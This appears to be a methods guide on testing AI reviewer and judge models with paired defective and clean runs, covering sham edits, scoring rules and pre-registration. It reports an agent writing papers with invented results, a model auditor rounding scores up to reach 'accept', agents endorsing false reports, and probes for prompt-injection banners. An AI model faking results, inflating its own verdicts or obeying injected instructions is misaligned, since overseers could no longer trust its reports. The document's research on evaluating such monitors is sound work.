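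When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same stored responses, every pass or fail outcome stayed the same. They conclude that a difference between two runs comes from the fault, not from noise. But they ran all their agents at temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely next word. A pipeline that runs at a higher temperature may be less stable.

Rerunning from the start is simpler. The 2026 preprint *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* pairs each run containing an injected error with a separate clean run by the same model on the same task, with the same prompt and temperature. It has 1,085 pairs from seven models. The average difference between the two groups is taken across the variation that users would see, but a single pair shows little about the error's effect because the two runs may have taken different steps. In the accounts pipeline,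 a rerun might retrieve a different document and never produce the 460 that the injector is meant to alter.

Selecting pairs after the runs can undo the matching. The same preprint reports separately on pairs in which the injected run made at least one tool call and all its calls were valid. It treats this result as descriptive, not causal, because the selection depends on what happened in the injected run, which the defect may have influenced.

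Running each version several times reduces the noise within each base case. If the reviewer flags the sales-growth question in four of five defective runs and one of five clean runs, the estimated difference for that question is 0.6. A single pair could only have given −1, 0 or 1. For the accounts study, it is reasonable to branch at the injection point, run both copies several times from there, and add a smaller set of complete reruns to check that the recorded beginnings weren't unusual.

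### Leakage and sham edits

Even a well-matched pair can reveal which version is defective. The injector may save its file with a new timestamp or different spacing, or write 640.0 in a table where every other figure is a whole number. A language model that plants the error may also smooth the sentence around it. A reviewer that reacts to these traces will appear to detect defects.

The remedy is a sham edit, a harmless change that gives the clean twin the same traces of editing as the defective version. In the accounts study, the injector would open the clean file, replace 460 with 460, and save it in the same way. If a language model rewrites a sentence to plant an error, the same model can reword that sentence in the clean twin without changing its meaning. Ghafouri made 60 sham-edited runs by reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a reported number, and confirmed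 that all 60 still passed the grader and the step checker.

Keeping some untouched clean versions as well shows how much the traces of editing matter. Suppose the reviewer flags 20 of 100 untouched versions, 30 of 100 sham-edited ones and 60 of 100 defective ones. Editing alone then accounts for 10 flags, and *J* falls from 0.40 to 0.30 when sham-edited versions replace untouched ones as the twins.

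A sham edit is useful only if it closely resembles the defect. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise steps at which a web-browsing agent had been shown a screenshot with an attacker's instructions in a banner. The probe reached an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

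However, every attacked screenshot had an added banner and no clean one did, so the probe might have learned to recognise banners. The pre-registered plan included a test with harmless banners, which the probe barely distinguished from clean screens (AUC 0.537). That looked reassuring, but those banners also differed from the malicious ones in colour, length and style. After seeing the 0.998, Li and colleagues added three controls on the same screenshots, with the banner in the same position and colour, and with the same font where there was text:

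| Banner content | AUC against clean screens | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated scrambled text from clean screens as well as it separated real attacks from clean screens, but it couldn't distinguish scrambled text from attacks. Most of the 0.998 could therefore come from the presence of banner text. The probe may still be somewhat sensitive to meaning, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 matched pairs. The evidence is thin because the test set had only 20 browsing sessions and the researchers wrote only five harmless instructions. The 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference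 is possible. Li and colleagues call these results exploratory because they designed the controls after seeing the main result.

They found an even more obvious leak where the attack was in the page's text or a tool's output. The probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771 there, while a classifier given just four numbers about each step scored 1.000 on both. One of the four was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean counterpart, which was zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one, so that number alone was enough to identify the attacked steps.

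Before testing any reviewer, researchers can run a similar check on their own twins by trying to guess which version is defective from length, spacing and number format. Some defects inherently change these features. A missing item, for example, shortens the answer, so the sham edit in the clean twin should remove a harmless phrase of about the same length. A probe trained on labelled pairs is especially likely to use these clues, but an untrained reviewer may also object to text that looks oddly edited.

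### Clean twins that are not clean

A clean twin lacks the planted defect but may have other faults. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint unrelated to the message study by Zhou and colleagues, shows how much these faults can matter. The pipeline analyses X-ray data and writes new software tools when it needs them. Each tool must pass a set of automatic checks and then a code review by a language model from a different provider than the model that wrote it. The reviewer keeps no memory between submissions.

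To test these safeguards, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and prepared 69 control changes without planted defects. The defects included invented values, a reversed sign, a confusion of degrees with radians, and tests that could never fail. The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the reviewer rejected 46 of the remaining 47. The one that got through belonged to the group of tests that check nothing. (Eleven of the planted errors came from objections that earlier reviewer models had raised in real use. Those models were from the same GPT family as the reviewer tested here, which may have made the defects easier for it to find.)

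All 69 controls passed the automatic checks, but the reviewer rejected 40 of them, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Its detection rate was 46/47 = 0.98 and its false-alarm rate was 40/69 = 0.58, so *J* was 0.40. The imaginary accounts reviewer had the same *J* but caught only 60% of the defects. The astrophysics controls aren't one-to-one twins of the defects, so the comparison is looser than in a paired design.

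Zhou then tried eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls. Together they made 113 false rejections, each time judging the tests inadequate. According to Zhou, most of these objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code. The GPT models were also inconsistent, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the same defect-free package.

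Weaknesses like these limit how high *J* can go. Let *w* be the probability that the reviewer flags a version for a natural weakness, whether or not it contains a planted defect, and let *d* be the probability that it notices the planted defect in a version it wouldn't otherwise flag. Then

detection rate = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *d*, false-alarm rate = *w*, and so *J* = (1 − *w*) × *d*.

With *w* = 0.58, even a reviewer that noticed every planted defect would have a *J* of only 0.42. If the defective packages had natural weaknesses as often as the controls did, the astrophysics reviewer's *J* of 0.40 was close to the maximum.

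### Is a justified objection a false alarm?

If the study measures how much planting a defect changes the reviewer's verdict, an objection to a natural weakness counts as a false alarm, because the reviewer would probably have raised it against the defective twin too. But if the study measures whether the reviewer wastes people's time, a justified objection isn't a false alarm, and a developer might welcome it.

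Suppose that 12 of the 20 flags on clean twins in the accounts study point to a real weakness, such as an answer that leaves out a merger which explains most of the growth. The defective versions have the same weakness, and the reviewer flagged those 12 too. Suppose also that 45 of its 60 flags on defective versions name the planted defect, and that 3 of its 20 flags on clean twins allege the error that the other version really contains. The results then depend on the scoring:

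| Treatment | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every flag | 60/100 | 20/100 | 0.40 |
| Excuse the 12 justified flags on clean twins | 60/100 | 8/100 | 0.52 |
| Drop the 12 affected pairs | 48/88 | 8/88 | 0.45 |
| Count only flags that name the planted defect | 45/100 | 3/100 | 0.42 |

Excusing justified flags inflates the score, because the 12 objections no longer count against the reviewer on the clean twins but still count as detections on the defective versions. Dropping both versions of each affected pair avoids this, though the remaining cases may be easier than the ones removed.

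Both treatments rely on adjudicators to decide whether an objection is justified. If the adjudicators look only at flagged controls, they can find reasons to excuse the reviewer but will never find a weakness it missed. They should therefore examine all the clean twins, or at least a random sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing what the reviewer decided. The people who checked the cases for *SSCBench* also worked without seeing how the tested agents had performed.

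The researchers can also repair the controls. They would add the missing merger to the base case and rebuild both twins, because repairing only the clean one would introduce a second difference between them. Repairing only what one reviewer complained about tailors the controls to that reviewer and makes a rival that objects to other weaknesses look worse. Heavily repaired work may also be cleaner than anything the pipeline normally produces, in which case the study will underestimate the false-alarm rate in everyday use.

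Counting only flags that name the planted defect requires a rule for matching flags to defects, and it penalises a reviewer whose objection is right but vague. It can also rule out false alarms by definition, since a clean twin has no planted defect to name. In the astrophysics study, a language model read the reviewer's 46 rejections of defects and judged that 44 named the planted one. That gives a detection rate of 44/47, or 94%, but there is no comparable figure from the controls to subtract.

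Shah and colleagues avoid this gap by defining the target error so that it also applies to correct answers. They count how often a judge wrongly claims that a valid document has been replaced, and they keep this count separate from the count of findings of any kind. The accounts study can do the same by counting the clean twins in which the reviewer claims to find the error planted in the other version, as in the last row of the table.

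Researchers can make repairs most safely in a pilot, using objections from several reviewers and a human reader, before they freeze the 100 base cases. They can then use the total number of flags as the main result, because counting flags requires no judgement about which objections are justified. They can report the adjudicated and named-defect counts beside it.

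## Deciding what counts as a detection

Even a plain count of flags needs a rule for what counts as a flag. A reviewer may write a page of comments, give a score out of ten and tick "approve", and the comments may contradict the tick. The researchers have to decide which of these to use, and who or what will apply the rule.

### Four outcomes that are easy to merge

Suppose that in the sales-growth case, the writer ignores the calculator's 60% because the annual report gives sales growth as 15%. The reviewer comments that the extractor's 640 contradicts the 460 in the accounts, then approves the work, and the user gets the right answer.

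| Outcome | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Did the reviewer record that something was wrong? | Yes |
| Named | Did it identify the planted defect? | Yes |
| Acted on | Did the pipeline stop or correct the work because of the flag? | No |
| Correct output | Was the final answer right? | Yes |

Researchers who read the comments would record a detection here, while those who read only the approval would record a miss. Those who check only the final answer would record a success, even though the reviewer did not contribute to it.

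The imaginary study of 100 pairs could produce all four of these results from the same runs:

| Outcome | Defective versions | Clean twins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Named the planted defect | 45 | 3 | +42 |
| Sent back for correction | 30 | 12 | +18 |
| Final answer correct | 41 | 93 | −52 |

The pipeline sends back only half of the defective versions that the reviewer flagged. Holding back every flagged answer might therefore help more than using a better reviewer, though it would also hold back 20 clean twins.

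Reviewer models sometimes approve work they have just criticised. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had an AI agent write research papers with invented results and had three language models review them. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a preprint on research packages meant for AI agents to read, a model auditor flagged one type of planted defect as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the matching score as far as its instructions required. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded up its overall mean just enough to reach "accept". The preprint suggests that the model should only list its findings and that ordinary software should compute the verdict from them.

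A score can rise while detection falls. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two models 165 conference submissions, with and without their figures. With the figures, the models found fewer errors and gave higher scores, so a low score would have been a poor proxy for detection.

Acting on a flag also has stages, because an agent can stop endorsing a false report without repairing the defect behind it. In *SSCBench*, 27 agents saw the evidence of a suppressed booking change too late, and 26 of them no longer endorsed the false report at the end. Another 17 saw the evidence in time but relied on the report anyway, and 14 of them still endorsed it at the end. Researchers who want to know whether a pipeline repairs such a defect have to check whether the booking was actually changed.

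### How scoring methods fail

The simplest scorer searches for a token that exists only because of the injection. If the planted sales figure is 643.7 and no document contains that number, software can look for it in the reviewer's comments. A validator compares a structured report, such as a form with fields for the component and the wrong value, with an answer key. Model judges and human raters can read free text. Each method makes its own errors:

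| Scorer | A detection it may miss | Something it may wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the planted token | "Growth looks four times too high" | "Sales of 643.7 million are well sourced" |
| Validator with an answer key | A correct objection entered in the wrong field | An entry that matches a mistake in the key |
| Model as judge | A terse or oddly worded objection | A vague doubt, if the judge knows what the defect is |
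| Human rater | An objection buried in a long review | A plausible objection that the rater doesn't check |

The token search also rules out nearly all false alarms by definition, because the token can't appear in the clean twin.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automatic scorers are wrong. Three experts read the full records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks for tool-using agents and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). The two benchmarks that score by fixed rules had error rates of 9.8% and 20.0%, and the two that use model judges had rates of 13.5% and 30.5%, so neither method was clearly better.

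The fixed rules produced both false failures and false passes. In one task, a user cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the rule required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the request to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because it had left the database unchanged, as the rule required.

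The least accurate model judge writes new criteria for every task each time it runs. In 23 complete reruns of the same 95 tasks, the benchmark's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent also started from scratch in every rerun, so the judge accounts for only part of that spread.

Model judges can also confuse the presence of a defect with a reaction to it. *SSCBench* tested a judge that was told what the injected fault was and asked whether the agent had relied on it. The judge wrongly answered yes for 16 of 20 faulted runs in which the agent hadn't relied on the fault, but for only 5 of 32 clean runs. It also found the exact step where reliance began in only 49% of the runs that had one. In the accounts study, a judge of this kind might credit the reviewer with noticing the altered figure because the judge itself can see it. This would inflate the detection rate but not change the false-alarm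 rate.

Human raters are slow. The experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 10.8 minutes of combined time per task. At that rate, the 200 verdicts in the accounts study would take about 36 hours.

### Why to report a strict and a lenient rule

A strict rule requires the reviewer to name the planted defect, while a lenient rule accepts any flag. Both rates in *J* have to come from the same rule. In the accounts study, subtracting the lenient false-alarm rate from the strict detection rate would give 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, and subtracting the strict false-alarm rate from the lenient detection rate would give 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57.

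Reporting the pair also helps explain the 15 flags on defective versions that didn't name the defect. Among the 97 clean twins in which the reviewer didn't allege the planted error, it raised some other objection to 17, or about 18%. At that rate, it would have raised unrelated objections to about 10 of the 55 defective versions in which it didn't name the defect. So perhaps 5 of the 15 flags were vague detections, and the other 10 were objections it would have raised anyway.

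Researchers who choose a detection rule after seeing the results can pick the one that makes those results look best. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a model judge 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions, then repeated the identical requests the next day. The full ranking was the same in 78% of cases, the top candidate was the same in 95%, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order. All three figures describe the same data, in which 22 rankings changed. The researchers had registered the strictest rule, which required the full ranking to match, with a threshold of 99%, so they reported a failure, but under either of the other rules they could have called the judge nearly stable.

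### One injected error, three scorers

The choice of scorer can change even the sign of a result. In the single-author preprint *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Bhaskar Gurram tested agents that answer questions using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Software intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number, or a date 180 days away. The tool then returned a proper result for the wrong request. The agent couldn't reject the altered argument, so it could recover only by noticing that the result didn't fit.

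Of the 1,085 pairs of runs, 35 come from the model o3-mini and 175 from each of six others. Gurram scored all of them in several ways, and the outcome in each case was whether the run ended wrong:

| Scorer | Wrong without injection | Wrong with injection | Difference in points | Pairs wrong only with injection | Pairs wrong only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | 286 | 47 |
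| Panel of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | 118 | 91 |
| Substring rule | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 | 76 | 111 |

The last two columns count the discordant pairs, in which the two runs received different verdicts, and these counts determine the difference. For the validator, the difference is (286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.4 to 25.5 points. The panel's interval, −0.2 to 5.6 points, includes zero.

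The validator is a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned. It accepts a run only if the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, left any records in the right state, and reported values that the correct results support. The other two scorers compared the agent's answer with a stored reference, but none of the references contained an answer. Of the 356 that weren't empty, 265 described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and 91 repeated the question. None contained a value that wasn't already in the question.

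A judge with such a reference can't tell whether a temperature is right. The panel called about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the injection, so the injection could change few verdicts. The substring rule accepts any answer that contains one of the first few longer words of the reference, so an answer about the weather in Manchester matches "Weather analysis for London". This explains the missing effect. Gurram also attributes the negative sign to it, but it doesn't explain why the rule accepted more answers with the injection than without.

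The validator rejects any run in which the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, which could amount to counting the injection itself as an error. This was the first failure it recorded in 157 of the 286 pairs. In 135 of those, the answer also reported values that the correct results didn't support. If the other 22 runs counted as correct and nothing else changed, the difference would still be about 20 points.

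The validator also depends on its answer key. The benchmark's stored lists of correct tool calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram derived the correct calls from the questions. With the stored lists, measured accuracy without injection would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. He also developed some of the validator's rules while looking at parts of the same data. The size of the effect may be specific to these simulated tools. The comparison between scorers is more reliable because they all judged the same pairs.

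The results by model show again why detection can't be judged from the final answer. Five models had increases of 25 to 36 points, but Gemini-2.0-Flash's increase was only 0.6 points. It called no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt, and about 95% of its runs were wrong with or without an injection. An earlier analysis had credited this model with rejecting 95% of the injections.

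### Testing the scorer

A scorer's errors affect *J* in a predictable way if they are equally common in both twins. Let *s* be the probability that the scorer recognises a real flag, and *f* the probability that it records a flag where there is none. Then

measured *J* = (*s* − *f*) × true *J*.

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a true *J* of 0.40 shrinks to 0.32. When the error rates are the same for both twins, they weaken a result without reversing it, as long as *s* is larger than *f*. When the rates differ between the twins, the result can move in either direction. Something like this probably happened in Gurram's data for DeepSeek-V3, where the validator found an increase of 32.6 points and the panel found a decrease of 6.3.

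To estimate *s*, researchers need positive controls, meaning reviews that they know contain a detection. The controls have to be as hard to score as the real cases. "The extractor changed 460 to 640" is too easy if real reviewers write "the revenue base seems inconsistent with note 4". The controls also have to cover every type of defect, as a test by Zhu and Zhang shows. A model judge ranked one correct solution against nine with known arithmetic slips. It placed the correct solution higher in 79% of comparisons when the slip changed the result by 0.1% to 1%, and in 99% when the slip changed it by 10% to 100%.

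Overall, the judge spotted larger errors more often, mostly because different types of slip produced errors of different sizes. Within four of the five types, it did no better on larger errors. In one group of 36 comparisons with large off-by-one errors, it preferred the correct solution only a third of the time. If the controls had been drawn from a convenient type of slip, the same judge could have looked almost perfect.

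Estimating *f* also requires giving the scorer cases with nothing to find. These should include reviews of untouched, true claims, some of them surprising, such as a correct statement that a company's sales grew by 60%. They should also include reviews that pass a defective version without comment, because the judge in *SSCBench* made most of its false claims on runs that contained a fault.

Random codes keep the scorer from telling the twins apart by their file names, but its answer labels can also affect its judgments, even if they are single letters. In an early version of their instrument, Zhu and Zhang had a model answer A or B to say whether a partial solution would turn out to be correct. When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the model's ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63 (1 means the same order, −1 the opposite). Researchers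 can guard against this by swapping the answer labels in half the cases.

A second scorer should then judge a sample without seeing the first one's verdicts. For *SSCBench*, three people labelled 120 runs without knowing which agent had produced them or seeing the software's verdicts. A fourth person settled every disagreement, including two-to-one splits. Agreement can vary between outcomes, so researchers should report it for each. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a preprint that tests tool-calling agents under disturbances, human annotators checked an automatic scorer on 140 records. They agreed with it in 89.5% of comparisons on whether the task had succeeded, but in only 81.4% on the main error.

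However, annotators can agree on a wrong verdict. Gurram's three annotators were unanimous on 91 of 100 runs, but they had worked from the same empty references as the model judges. Their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of the 85 runs the validator could score. One person checked these 18 against the correct tool results and found that the validator was right on 16, the annotators were right on none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool.

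The remaining test is to score the same material twice. Zhu and Zhang pre-registered this as a condition for continuing to a larger study, and their instrument failed it. A language model read part of each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the chance that each solution would end in the right answer. For requests repeated in the same session, the median rank correlation between the two orderings had to be at least 0.90, but it was 0.400. Every engineering check had passed. All 3,312 requests received a response, with no retries or transport errors, and every pair of readings was complete.

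The estimates themselves had changed by a median of only 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two closest estimates in a group typically differed by less than a billionth, so even a tiny change could reorder them. This was partly because of the tasks. In about 84% of them, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank.

The next-day failure had a different cause. In a follow-up, identical requests produced the same full ranking in about 80% of cases whether they were sent hours or a day apart, and services from four providers had medians between 74% and 88%. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

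A yes-or-no verdict on whether a comment names a defect has fewer ways to change than a ranking, so the 0.400 figure does not predict how stable verdicts will be in the accounts study. The researchers can measure their scorer's stability by scoring the pilot reviews twice and counting the verdicts that change. If too many change, they can decide in advance to score every review three or five times, use the majority verdict, and record every vote.

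## Writing the hypotheses and rules down before the data

The same runs of the accounts study give a *J* from 0.40 to 0.52, depending on how the researchers treat the flags. Pre-registration requires them to record one rule for treating the flags before they see any data.

### What registration prevents

The choice of outcome can even reverse a comparison between two reviewers. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a single-author preprint, had language models read 110 defective and 150 correct programs eight times each and grade every problem they found as blocking or advisory. The registered rule counted a program as flagged if any of the eight readings found a blocking problem. In a later analysis, labelled exploratory, a problem of either grade was enough:

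| What counts as a flag | Reviewer | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocking problem | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.14 |
| A blocking problem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.00 |
| Any problem | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.15 |
| Any problem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.25 |

Someone who wanted either model to win could have found a rule that made it win. (The correct programs weren't twins of the defective ones, and the two models ran with different sampling settings, so neither rule gives a fair ranking.)

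Exclusions give researchers just as much room to change the result. Suppose a weak reviewer flags 30 of the 100 defective versions and 25 of the clean twins, giving a *J* of 0.05. The researchers look at ten pairs in which it flagged only the clean twin, decide that those twins weren't really clean, and drop the pairs. That leaves 30 flags on 90 defective versions and 15 on 90 clean twins, and *J* rises to 0.17. All ten twins may have been faulty, but the researchers never looked for faults in the pairs that favoured the reviewer.

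Researchers can also reverse a hypothesis after seeing the results. If they expect longer instructions to improve a reviewer and find that they make it worse, they can easily think of a reason, such as distraction, and write the paper as if they had expected that result all along. A one-sided test checks for an effect in only one direction, so choosing that direction after seeing the data raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 10%.

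### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Investigators registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

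Registration could have produced the fall by stopping investigators from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, their investigators could have made that measure the main outcome and claimed success.

However, registration and publication period coincide completely in these data, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a shift towards tougher comparisons, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They also mention that fewer effective drugs may have been in development, which is harder to rule out.

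Psychology has a stricter form of registration called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary articles and 44% of 71 registered reports. Part of that gap probably comes from the journals' promise to publish registered reports even if the results are negative.

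The evidence for ordinary pre-registration, without such a promise, is weaker. In a comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't pre-registered, the pre-registered ones did not have a detectably lower share of positive results or detectably smaller effects. They did have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed. So a dated plan may do less to stop selective reporting than the heart trials suggest, especially if nobody compares the finished paper with the plan.

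### When the analyst is a language model

AI agents make it easy to try many analyses of the same data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four language models a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand (the quantity to estimate). The agents chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to use, and then had to declare whether the hypothesis was supported. One of the three datasets was used to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and another came from a trial of AI assistance in programming. Each run took at most an hour.

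Agents with the same data, hypothesis and estimand often reached opposite verdicts, and the wording of the prompt shifted the verdicts in a predictable direction. Some agents were told the hypothesis was implausible, others got a neutral or favourable prompt, and those given the most extreme prompt were openly encouraged to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

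These figures include only analyses that passed a check by another language model, which rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme prompt and 21% of those with the sceptical one, so it caught many of the worst analyses, but the verdicts of those that passed still depended on the prompt. An honest researcher wouldn't use the extreme prompt, so the 34 to 66 points reflect what a determined searcher could get past the check more than they reflect ordinary disagreement.

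Registering an estimand isn't enough for a defect-injection study. If an agent will analyse the data, the researchers should register the finished analysis program and run it once the verdicts are in, instead of asking the agent for a new analysis.

### What the registration has to fix

A registration should settle every choice that could change the result and might otherwise be made later. The estimand should specify which cases the study averages over, because an average over all 100 pairs differs from one over only the pairs that the pipeline answered correctly. The defect list should come with the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that anyone can reproduce the assignment of defects to base cases and check that the researchers didn't reshuffle until they liked it. The registration should also list the model versions, because software updates can change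 the results. Mohammadi saw one update cut the flags on clean runs from 33 to 23.

A stopping rule prevents researchers from adding pairs until the result looks good. They also have to say which tests belong to one family and so share a correction for the multiple chances of a false positive. And they need a verdict for every possible result, including unexpected ones.

A registration for the accounts study could read as follows:

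| Item | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The reviewer flags defective versions more often than their clean twins. |
| Estimand | *J*, averaged over the 100 listed base cases, with equal weight for each. |
| Primary outcome | Whether the reviewer ticks "problem found" in its only verdict on each version. |
| Defects and seed | The attached list of 100 defects, five for each of the 20 combinations of type and component. Seed 4127 assigns them to base cases and orders the calls. |
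| Models | The attached list of exact model versions, settings, prompts and software. All calls run in one session. |
| Scoring rule | Software reads the tick box. Comments don't affect the primary outcome. |
| Exclusions | We drop both versions of a pair if either call returns no verdict after three attempts. We drop nothing else and report exclusions for each combination. |
| Stopping rule | We stop after 100 pairs. Nobody calculates *J* before then. |
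| Family of tests | The primary test stands alone. *J* for named defects and *J* for each of the five defect types form a second family of six tests, which cannot change the main verdict. |

| Verdict | 95% interval for *J* | Example | What we will report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Wholly above 0 | 0.05 to 0.30 | The reviewer can tell defective work from clean work to some extent. |
| Reversed | Wholly below 0 | −0.30 to −0.05 | The reviewer flags clean work more often, and our hypothesis was wrong. |
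| Practically equivalent | Includes 0 and stays between −0.15 and 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.12 | Any difference is too small to matter. |
| Inconclusive | Includes 0 and reaches −0.15 or 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.20 | The study cannot tell. |

Every possible interval fits exactly one row. Without the words "includes 0", an interval from 0.01 to 0.13 would count as both supported and practically equivalent. Under these rules it counts only as supported, and the researchers would add that the difference is too small to matter.

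The margin of 0.15 is a compromise. If a reviewer with no skill flagged a fifth of both versions at random, the interval would extend about 0.11 on either side of the estimate, so with a margin of 0.10 the study could hardly ever reach the third verdict. Dong registered no margin, and so describes intervals that contain zero only as failing to exclude it, never as evidence that two conditions are alike.

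### Verdict rules in practice

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026), a preprint on four pre-registered studies, used stricter verdict rules in a defect-injection experiment. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the software that reads its answers. An automated search had found a harness that appeared to improve a small model's answers to questions about ageing, and the gain reappeared on new questions. Later audits found that the program calling the model had been sending it the correct answer with each question. Repeating the experiment couldn't have revealed this, because the repetition used the same program.

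Xu and Chen therefore injected six defects from that episode, one at a time, into a pipeline of the same kind. They tested whether replication, meaning repeating the measurement on fresh questions, would detect the defects. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that replication would reproduce each defect's distortion of the score instead of exposing it.

Let *D*<sub>S</sub> be the distortion on the questions used to select a harness, *D*<sub>R</sub> the distortion on fresh questions, and Γ the difference, *D*<sub>R</sub> − *D*<sub>S</sub>. With a margin of 0.05, or five percentage points of accuracy, the rules and results for the 21 combinations of defect and model in the first two studies were:

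| Verdict | Rule | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The intervals for *D*<sub>S</sub> and *D*<sub>R</sub> lie wholly outside ±0.05 on the same side, and the interval for Γ lies wholly inside | 9 |
| Fails | At least one of the three intervals lies wholly on the wrong side of its boundary | 4 |
| Inconclusive | Neither of the above | 7 |
| Not evaluable | The defect could not have moved the score by more than 0.05 | 1 |

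For example, one defect changed the stored correct answer for 20.5% of the questions given to the model Qwen3-14B. It lowered measured accuracy by 9.7 points on the first set of questions and by 9.0 points on the fresh set. Someone who repeated the measurement with fresh questions would have got nearly the same wrong number and taken it as confirmation.

But that is one of only two informative cases among the nine. In the other seven, the design determined the distortion in advance. For example, one defect scored every unreadable answer as if the model had chosen "A". The distortion is then the share of questions where the model's answer was unreadable and the correct answer was "A", and that share will be similar in any two large samples from the same source.

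Xu and Chen say much the same about the audit checks they ran on the pipelines. They had designed the checks around the signatures of these defects, so they call the table of which check detected which defect "largely true by construction". The real test was whether the checks raised false alarms on seven clean pipelines. One check, which compared the tokens sent with those intended, raised none. Another raised one on all seven, so its *J* can't be above zero.

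Dong's experiment with scientific results also combined a guaranteed result with an uncertain one. A rule-based check compared the numbers in a report with those in its results file and run log. It flagged all 49 cases in which the files disagreed and none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three, which was predictable from how the check works. A language model flagged 23 of those 25 consistent errors, a result that could not be predicted in the same way. In the accounts study, a rule that compares the extractor's figures with the documents is bound to catch the change from 460 to 640. The researchers should list such guaranteed results in the registration as checks that the set-up works, and not count them as supported hypotheses.

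Rules written in advance may still be ambiguous or too demanding. After seeing their results, Xu and Chen found a gap in their rules that allowed one combination to be read as either a failure or inconclusive. They followed the general rule already used in their frozen analysis program and reported both counts. For another defect, they had calculated that the claim would be judged to hold only about half the time even if the distortion was exactly the same in both samples, so an inconclusive verdict there means little.

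Researchers can find both problems early by writing the verdict rules as a program and running it on simulated data. In the accounts study, they could generate a thousand sets of 200 verdicts for each of three true values of *J* (0, 0.2 and −0.2), then count how often the program returns each outcome.

### Pilots, hashes and timestamps

Before registering, the researchers need a pilot, a small trial on cases that will not enter the main study. A pilot can reveal broken software and thresholds that no reviewer could meet. It may also change the hypotheses, in which case the registration should report the change. Xu and Chen added one of their fourth study's four comparisons after the pilot, although under the pilot's rules its outputs were not supposed to change the hypotheses. They dated and explained the change in the registration and kept the pilot data out of the main study.

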